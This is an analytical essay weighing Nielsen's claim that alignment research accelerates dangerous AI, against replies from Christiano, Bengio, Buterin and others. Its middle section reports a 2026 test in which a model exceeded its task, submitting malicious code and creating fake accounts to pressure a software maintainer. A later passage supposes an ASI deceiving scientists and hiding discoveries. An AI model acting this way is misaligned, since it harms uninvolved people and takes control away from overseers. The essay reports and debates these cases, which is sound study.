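Alignment work could do harm by bringing the danger closer and still be worthwhile if it prevented a worse disaster. Sharmake, replying to Nielsen on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks alignment is still net positive but agrees, for Nielsen's reasons, that it is no longer the top priority. He doesn't say how he weighs the harm against the benefit.

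A LessWrong commenter argues that American and Chinese companies are racing towards superintelligence and neither country seems worried about making AI too smart, so alignment research is "the only organized effort aimed at making the outcome human-friendly". The commenter hopes that AI will do decades of alignment research in much less time, and considers a global pause unlikely but not impossible. Nielsen's objection would no longer apply if the race would continue at the same speed without alignment work. But he thinks alignment work helps to fund the race, and the commenter doesn't address that.

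Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that researchers need to solve the simple problems before they can study the hard ones. Without RLHF, they would have spent their time on crude fixes for obvious bad behaviour. He accepts that RLHF is seriously limited because it rewards answers that look good to people, and some of those answers are bad. Researchers can learn from that failure, but RLHF alone can't be relied on to fix it.

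Suppose alignment work brings ASI forward by *s* years, each extra year of preparation would have cut the risk of catastrophe by *v* percentage points, and the work itself cuts the risk by *r* points. By this rough calculation, the work does net harm if *s* × *v* is greater than *r*.

The following values are only illustrative. If an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by two percentage points, then losing four weeks, Christiano's upper estimate for ChatGPT, raises it by about 0.15 points. Alignment work would need to achieve very little to make up for that. If alignment work as a whole has brought ASI forward by three years, the increase is six points, and alignment work would have to prevent a good deal of the risk from loss of control to offset it. So Nielsen's argument holds only if alignment work has brought ASI forward by years or achieves almost nothing. Christiano's figures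 don't rule out a speed-up of years, because they cover only his own early work and one product, but Nielsen hasn't shown that either condition is true.

### Is alignment well supplied?

Nielsen's career advice can be right even if his accusation is wrong, as long as the market supplies enough alignment. Several events in 2026 are relevant here. The people who reported them weren't discussing Nielsen, so the connection is an inference.

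In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

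The test was unusually permissive, since AISI had left internet access on and the model ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Cyber Daily reported that a configuration error had also left the tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. But alignment training should restrain a model even when the safeguards are off. AISI told Cyber Daily it hadn't been clear before that models with such training needed explicit instructions.

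In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were worst in Mythos 5.

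Anthropic had obvious commercial reasons to prevent this, and it seems to be putting in the effort. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases after other incidents in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. So a company can want alignment, spend heavily on it and still not get enough. That doesn't quite refute Nielsen, because his claim is about what one more person would add. A problem can remain unsolved because too few people work on it, or because it is so hard that extra people make little difference.

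In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames a shortage of investment, writing that "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would hurt them too much. This contradicts Nielsen if "safety" includes alignment. Yet Benton left to join METR, an organization that independently assesses AI risks, the sort of move Nielsen recommends.

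Alignment that holds up in unfamiliar situations is especially hard to achieve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside AI models, has shifted from trying to explain them fully to work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The shift makes sense given the incidents, but it leaves less effort for long-term work.

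Nielsen's own theory of markets suggests that the gaps should be where failures don't quickly cost companies money. Customers soon notice a rude or disobedient chatbot, so companies fix it. But the software maintainer in AISI's test wasn't a customer, and a model that behaves well until it meets an unfamiliar situation may not cost its developer anything for years. By Nielsen's criteria, preventing those harms is partly non-market safety, even though it is also alignment. So his rule, though good advice for someone who would make chatbots more agreeable, is much weaker advice for someone who would study why good behaviour breaks down.

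### Why Bengio also wants people to leave

On October 8, 2026, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He and Nielsen agree that the companies' safety work often serves their products. Bengio writes that this work doesn't slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He also recognizes the motivated reasoning that Nielsen describes, because he was once guilty of it.

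But Bengio's main fear is loss of control. He told the UN Security Council in September that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In his appeal he says companies have given safety research a lower priority, so he thinks the world needs more alignment work and that it should happen outside those companies. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero needs staff, so Bengio has an interest in the answer too.

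He is gentler than Nielsen about those who stay, and grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. They don't seem complacent. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning about the race, key colleagues publicly endorsed it while staying at the company. Benton describes former colleagues who are terrified of what they are building, but expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop. That fear is reasonable for one person deciding alone. But Bengio is addressing all of them, and the fear applies much less if many leave at once, since experienced researchers are hard to replace in large numbers.

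LawZero would pass one of Nielsen's tests because it builds expertise outside the big companies, but it wouldn't remove his basic objection. If LawZero learns how to make a powerful AI dependable, other people can use that knowledge to make dependable AIs for purposes that Bengio would hate.

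## What does Nielsen propose instead, and would it work?

Nielsen wants more people to work on the world around the AI, including laws, institutions and buildings. In a footnote to the postscript, he argues that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, not of the system alone. A company that builds a "safe ASI" and leaves everything else unchanged therefore hasn't made ASI safe.

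### The example of fire

Anyone can start a fire for free, and every year some fires kill many people or do enormous damage. People have dealt with this by building with fire-resistant materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, rather than by inventing matches that can't burn down houses. Nielsen cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9% of its GDP in 2014, including $273 billion spent on protection, about five times the $55 billion in losses.

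The comparison illustrates how much protection can cost and how little of it people notice. Safety matches, which light only on a prepared surface, prevent accidents but don't stop arsonists, and Nielsen thinks much the same of alignment.

The comparison with fire has limits, though. Nielsen acknowledges that people developed their defences against fire over millennia, and they had countless small fires to learn from. Fire also can't study a building and look for a way round the sprinklers, as a rogue ASI might, so what happens inside the machine matters more with a rogue ASI than the comparison suggests.

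### Safety that no company wants to sell

Nielsen calls most of this work non-market safety, meaning safety that no company has a short-term commercial interest in providing. One of his examples is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. The market had dealt with a danger that customers could see. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which scientists took decades to understand. Governments then agreed in the protocol to phase out CFCs, and every UN member eventually ratified it.

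Nielsen notes that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them. After some hesitation, it supported the switch. AI companies have no substitute for ASI to sell, so the example is less encouraging for AI. Nielsen also thinks that the worse people expect a threat to be, the better they respond to it, but they can't agree whether ASI is a threat at all.

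### Three related strategies

The 2025 essay recommends differential technological development, d/acc and coceleration. A LessWrong commenter complained that it doesn't define any of them.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. The order matters because a defence is much more useful if it is ready before the weapon.

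Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can reliably tell defensive technologies from dangerous ones. A missile shield, for example, protects a country but also lets it attack with less fear of retaliation. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help people manage other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few would agree today. Yet he also called it at least plausible that using ASI for defence "may be absolutely essential", which is closer to his critics' view than anything in the 2025 essay.

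The term d/acc comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry cheap sensors that detect the virus. About 60% of them put on a mask when the sensor beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak without anyone ordering a lockdown.

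Buterin wants decentralization for political reasons. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and that when attack is easy the strongest end up in charge. He distrusts central control because the central authority can itself be the source of danger. He also doubts that slowing technology down can work forever, since whoever cheats gets ahead.

Coceleration is Nielsen's word for developing safety and capabilities together, on condition that safety keeps up. It is about pace, whereas differential technological development is about which technologies to build, and d/acc adds a view about who should hold power. Taken literally, coceleration is very demanding, because developers would have to hold back capabilities whenever safety fell behind. Nielsen believes that governance is already improving much more slowly than people's control over nature, so by his standard coceleration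 should now mean slowing down. He includes "pause or slowdown" in his list of worthwhile work.

### Taxes, DNA orders and clean air

One of Nielsen's more concrete suggestions is a tax on AI danger, modelled on Pigouvian taxes, which make people pay for the harm their transactions do to others. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm, and so the tax, would be $10 million. If the true chance were 20 times higher, the tax should be $200 million.

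Nobody knows such chances nearly that precisely. Nielsen points out that official American estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon emissions have ranged from less than $10 under President Trump to more than $200 under President Biden, and carbon is much easier to measure. He therefore suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security vulnerabilities. He also notes that the tax on an ASI able to wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited. That amounts to a ban, so a government would still have to decide whether to allow such a system and be able to enforce its decision.

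Nielsen also suggests that companies that make DNA to order could use cryptography to protect their customers' privacy. Members of an industry consortium, which handled about 80% of this work in 2024, voluntarily check their customers and compare orders with a list of dangerous pathogens. They also keep records for at least eight years, which hackers or spies could use to learn customers' research plans. With the methods Nielsen describes, some of which a collaboration called SecureDNA has built into a prototype, a screening service could check an encrypted order without learning what it contains. The company could also keep an encrypted copy that only an outside authority could unlock, much as a judge authorizes a search. If a new pathogen appeared, investigators could find out whether anyone had ordered it.

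Nielsen hopes ideas like these could lead to "provably beneficial surveillance", which would be strong enough to prevent a catastrophe but compatible with a free society. Its limits would rest as far as possible on mathematics or the laws of nature, so people wouldn't have to trust the authorities. He calls it an idea of last resort and concedes in *Which Future?* that nobody yet knows how to do it.

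Nielsen has good reason to worry about the people doing the monitoring. In 2001, anthrax letters sent to American media and political offices killed five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Even with cryptography, stored records only help to find a culprit after an attack, which won't deter someone who expects to die.

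Making buildings safer from pathogens is less troubling. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-containment laboratory space costs at most a few times as much as property in San Francisco, with both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. He thinks people could afford to secure the whole built environment if biological disasters became bad enough, though he doesn't want everyone to live in a laboratory. The comparison makes this look more affordable than it is, because most of the world can't afford San Francisco prices. Still, cleaner air would also reduce ordinary disease, so it may be worth paying for even if Nielsen is wrong about ASI.

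### Buying time

All of this takes years, and Buterin says the most compelling objection to his original proposal came from people who expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years later. His first answer in *d/acc* is legal liability. He would hold users, developers and companies that offer AI liable, along with the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give those owners a reason to secure it.

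If that weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shut it down unless three major international bodies, including at least one without military ties, all signed an approval each week. Each approval would apply to every device or none, so nobody could secretly exempt particular devices.

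The design is clever, but it lets any one of three bodies switch off most of the world's AI, which is odd in a programme for decentralization. Governments would also have to agree to it before the emergency, early enough for manufacturers to build in the chips. Buterin himself thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and that governments exempt them from safety rules by default.

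### Whose power does the work increase?

Nielsen suggests that people deciding what to work on ask whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defence. He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always better at the margin. He admits that even defensive work will increasingly depend on AI and so probably strengthen the companies, a problem he struggles with himself.

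The test is useful for spotting work that mainly helps a company, but spreading power doesn't always make the world safer. In 2023, for example, Nielsen thought open-source AI might distribute power more fairly in the short term but would worsen the long-term problem, which is people having too much power. By the 2025 postscript, Nielsen was "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of open-source frontier models. Outsiders can test them more aggressively and openly, whereas companies' own models are tested by staff or by organizations with limited access that want to stay on good terms with the company.

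Nielsen is right to hold this view tentatively, because his case against guardrails relies on how easily people can remove them from open models. Better testing is a benefit, but a law could give independent testers access to closed models, and a company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

Nielsen admits in the postscript that he doesn't see "a full through line" to success, though he adds that the task may be no harder than building superintelligence. In February 2026, he still thought nobody was close to a convincing programme. He carries on because he thinks AI disasters could radically change what is politically realistic, so people should have ideas ready. This is sensible preparation, but it only helps if people survive those disasters.

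### Alignment as a problem for a civilization

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen says the real alignment problem is how a civilization can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. Technical alignment is one part of this problem. People would have to solve it again as new technologies appeared, and even ASIs that had wiped out humanity would have to worry about their own successors.

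Nielsen was already working towards this in January 2024, when he defined the problem as getting a liberal society to give strong priority to differential technological development without losing its liberal values. The 2026 version leaves out the term he had found so hard to define, but is very broad as a result. He admits that it may sound like "abstract motherhood and apple pie". It does at least rule out the hope that somebody will solve alignment once and for all.

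In 2026 Nielsen also makes a much stronger claim, that the idea of powerful and stably aligned AI systems "is an oxymoron", because people can easily remove guardrails and will always have reasons to do so. In 2025 he had accepted that researchers might build an aligned ASI, and that a safe world would need such systems.

The word "oxymoron" implies that the idea contradicts itself, which is a stronger claim than his argument supports. If people keep building and modifying powerful AIs, some will probably not be aligned, but it doesn't follow that a single well-protected system couldn't stay aligned. This matters because some of his critics are counting on a single aligned ASI.

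### Could an aligned ASI give better protection?

Chris Leong replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that strategies such as d/acc "only buy time" because they rely on imperfect defences. If people could build an aligned ASI, it might protect them far more reliably than any human institution and provide a stable, long-term solution. Nielsen would presumably answer that this is true of every defence, since he thinks a civilization never finishes the work of protecting itself. But Leong is right that a defence which occasionally fails isn't good enough if one failure could end humanity.

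Leong's solution has political problems of its own. A commenter on LessWrong argued that an ASI of this kind would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. The commenter expected that even if researchers solved the technical problem, the ASI would serve one country or company. Somebody else suggested telling the ASI to preserve existing institutions and to intervene only against existential or near-existential risks. Another idea was to let a few countries develop it under United Nations observers. The sceptical commenter thought that a truly global project would require something like a world government. So Leong's plan would still need the slow political work that Nielsen recommends, and perhaps more of it.

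In *Alignment is confinement* (2025), Steve Randy Waldman worries that if such an ASI worked as intended, "we would be pets" to it. If it tried to maximize human welfare and made a discovery that people could use for mass killing, it might keep the discovery secret, and even deceive scientists so that they were less likely to make it themselves. It could let people believe they were in charge, like a parent who loses games to a child on purpose.

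This is a serious problem for another LessWrong commenter's proposal to align ASI so that it never develops technologies that institutions can't handle. People could still develop those technologies, so the ASI would have to either stop them or leave the danger in place. The ASI's makers could avoid the situation Waldman describes by requiring it to be honest and refuse openly, much as governments admit that they keep weapon designs secret. People would then know that it was withholding something, but they still couldn't overrule it. The surveillance Nielsen hopes for raises a milder form of the same problem, since somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous.

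Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, raises the case of a singleton, a single agent or organization powerful enough to stop any rival from challenging it. If one is coming, Byrnes says, "alignment is the goal". Nielsen replies that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that work on it is likely to be well supplied. He adds that this work has probably brought a singleton closer in time but made it less likely to happen at all. He doesn't explain why, but it could be because several companies can use the same techniques and advance together.

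Byrnes has the stronger argument here. How much depends on a problem is separate from how many people work on it, and if a singleton is coming, almost everything depends on its goals. Nielsen's career advice could still be right if a singleton is unlikely, or if one more researcher would hardly affect its alignment, but he doesn't estimate that likelihood or that effect.

How well Nielsen's practical proposals would work also depends on whether people can control ASI, a point a LessWrong commenter made about strategy in general. If they can, his taxes and treaties could help govern its owners. If they can't, screening DNA orders and cleaning the air would leave other routes to disaster open. Of his suggestions, a pause does the most to address the danger of uncontrollable ASI, because it delays ASI.

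### Laws and company promises

Rules for AI can go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to do safety testing before releasing models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *d/acc*, Buterin rejects the criticism that the bill threatened open source, noting that it covered only the most powerful models. But he thinks it relied too much on training cost, because DeepSeek later trained a state-of-the-art model for only about $6 million.

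Nielsen doesn't expect companies to provide non-market safety themselves. In his 2024 "wise optimist" essay, he considered whether he had a duty to join one, and asked whether any was willing to give up growth for it. OpenAI had said it would be open, non-profit and governed by a board that put humanity above profit. Anthropic had said it would focus on research and not on products that drive the market. By Nielsen's account neither kept its word, and he wasn't optimistic that any leading company was willing to give up growth. Promises like these are easy to make, so a law that companies can't quietly drop is worth more, even if legislators have to keep revising it.
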